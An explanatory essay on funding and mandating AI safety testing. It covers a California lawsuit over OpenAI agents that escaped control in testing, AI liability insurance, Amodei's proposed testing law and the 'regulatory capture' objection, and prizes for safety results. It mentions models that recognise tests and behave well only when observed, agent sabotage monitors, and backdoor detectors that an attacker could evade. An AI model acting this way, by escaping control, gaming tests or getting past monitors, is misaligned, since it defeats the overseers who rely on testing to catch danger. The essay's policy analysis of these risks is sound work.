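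The state wants up to $2,500 from each of two defendants for each violation of the unfair competition law. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state also alleges OpenAI admitted to investigators that it lost control of agents during testing in more than 80 incidents, but publicly disclosed only 27. If a court counted one violation per defendant for each of 80 incidents, the penalties would total $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. The total could be far larger if the court counted a violation for every customer OpenAI misled.

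The state's other demands may matter more. It has asked for any profits from the alleged violations and for a court order requiring OpenAI to change its practices. Any such order could be years away, but an order to monitor every test, for example, would give OpenAI a legal duty to run something like the system that was switched off in July.

### What insurers cover

Insurers themselves have sometimes created demand for safety tests. The Hartford Steam Boiler company, founded in 1866, inspected the boilers it insured because an explosion would cost it money. Boilers exploded often enough for its inspectors to learn which faults were dangerous.

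Many insurers have begun by limiting their coverage of AI. Verisk, which writes standard policies for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in business liability policies from January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a much broader exclusion for claims involving almost any use of AI. An exclusion gives a company a reason to be careful, because the company will have to pay for the harm itself, but it doesn't specify which precautions to take.

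A few specialists do set conditions. Armilla, a Canadian firm that began offering AI liability cover through the Lloyd's of London market in 2025, assesses a customer's model before insuring it. If the model later performs much worse than it did in the assessment, the policy can cover the resulting claims. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up, has written a safety standard for AI agents and links its insurance to certification. To stay certified, a company must have its agents tested at least every three months for problems such as leaked data and harmful answers.

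These insurers are customers for safety tests, but mainly tests of ordinary failures in products that businesses use. No insurer has publicly made a frontier developer's cover depend on how the developer contains its most capable models during training. OpenAI had reportedly arranged up to $300 million of cover for AI risks by late 2025, which is small compared with the possible cost of a disaster.

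Compulsory insurance could go further, but its effect depends heavily on the amount of cover. The $20 million safeguard in the earlier example halves a 0.1 percent yearly chance of a $100 billion disaster. For an insurer covering losses up to $10 billion, the safeguard would save an average of $5 million a year. That is less than the safeguard costs, so the insurer would have no financial reason to insist on it. The saving would exceed the cost only with cover of more than $40 billion, and private insurers are unlikely to risk that much on one company.

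The US nuclear industry has a partial answer. A reactor's owner buys about $500 million of private insurance, and all the owners share the cost of a larger accident, up to a total of roughly $16 billion. This gives each owner a reason to care how the others run their reactors. AI companies in a similar pool might insist on common tests, but Congress would probably have to create the pool, and insurers would have to agree on the odds of an event that has never happened.

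### Amodei's proposal and the charge of regulatory capture

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a federal law that would create much more demand than the accord. Companies would assess a frontier model's risks whenever they began training it or using it internally. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test it for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The government could block its training or release. Independent evaluators would work inside the companies with roughly the access of an employee. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) explains that the law would also slow the use of new models to build stronger ones and moderate the pace of the whole industry.

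Licensing would let the government remove a bad auditor, and the power to block a model would give auditors the backing Karpf finds missing. Evaluators inside the companies could try new methods on the models that most need them, which university groups can rarely do. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they have complied with the law. That liability would give a company some reason to adopt a better test before the government required it.

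David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that big companies would use the rules to keep out competitors. He argued that large labs can absorb fixed costs but that the plan "does not work at all" for the many small custom models that businesses use (post quoted in VandeHei and Allen (2026), *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). His worry is reasonable, because a $10 million evaluation would take 0.1 percent of the revenue of a company with $10 billion in sales, but half the revenue of a company with $20 million. Large companies would also have an advantage if their own tests became the official ones.

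Lawmakers can avoid much of the problem by exempting small companies, as California did with its revenue threshold. In Europe, a company that adapts someone else's model normally takes on the duties of a model developer only if it uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. Customizing a model for a business usually takes far less. But as VandeHei and Allen note, a small model can be dangerous too, especially if anyone can download it and remove its safeguards.

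Anthropic would probably benefit from rules that it already follows and its competitors do not. That is a reason to check the proposal's details, but not to reject mandatory testing, since an independent regulator might want much the same tests. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026) sets out one rival proposal, six principles from Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat whose party takes control of the Senate in January. President Trump could still veto a bill.

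### Tests that go out of date

A test written into law can stay there long after it has stopped being useful. Companies can also learn to pass it without making their products safer. Volkswagen programmed about 11 million diesel cars to recognise an official emissions test and pollute less while it lasted. Researchers uncovered the cheating by measuring exhaust on the road. AI models make this problem worse because some recognise tests without being programmed to.

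Legislators can reduce the risk by requiring a result or a standard of care instead of naming a test. The EU's rules call for state-of-the-art methods, so a company that relied on a three-year-old test might break the law. But with flexible wording, a company and its regulator may disagree about which methods are good enough. Flexible wording also leaves the pass mark open. In 2025, xAI's policy used a published honesty test but set a very low pass mark, allowing the company to release a model that was dishonest just under half the time.

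Someone also has to do the groundwork before a rule can work. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law because it lists duties, such as evaluations and third-party audits, without stating the steps that have to come first. A law that required audits next month would not by itself produce people who know how to do them.

### Paying for results that nobody can specify

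Governments or charities could also promise to buy a safety result, as donors did with the pneumococcal vaccine. Nobody appears to have done this for AI safety. Prizes exist, but they are small. OpenAI has offered $25,000 for a single prompt that gets past its safeguards on ten dangerous biology questions. The prize works because anyone can check whether the prompt succeeds.

The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, tried a harder problem in 2022. It offered prizes for ways to train an AI system to report what it knows, even when a false answer would look better to its trainers. The centre received 197 proposals and paid out $274,000 for promising ideas, but none solved the problem. The judges could show why a proposal might fail, but they had no measurement that could prove one worked. A company could not have borrowed money against the prize, because it would not have known what it had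 to deliver.

A buyer could try a narrower specification. It might offer $50 million for a monitor that catches 95 percent of sabotage attempts by AI agents, with a false-alarm rate below 0.1 percent, on models the inventors have never seen. IARPA's TrojAI program tested its detectors in a similar way. A buyer who had paid when those detectors scored perfectly on language models would have bought one that an attacker could evade by using a less reliable trigger.

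For the hardest problems, it may not yet be possible to write a specification. VandeHei and Allen report that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI want labs to prove that their safeguards work before crossing each new capability threshold. But nobody knows what would count as proof that a model much more capable than its overseers will remain under control. A model that behaves well in every test may be safe, or it may behave well only because it detects that it is being tested.

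Some useful rules do not depend on solving that problem. An auditor can check that a monitor is running, that a test environment has no route to the internet and that staff respond to alarms. A rule requiring monitoring during every test would have created a customer for monitoring research before the Hugging Face attack.

Regulators can also ask for an argument instead of a test score. After an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, Britain began requiring offshore operators to make a written case that their platforms were safe. Under the EU code, companies similarly justify their decision to accept a model's remaining risks. A company that can't make a convincing case has a reason to pay for research that would help. But the regulator needs staff who can recognise a bad argument, and most people with that knowledge work for the AI companies.
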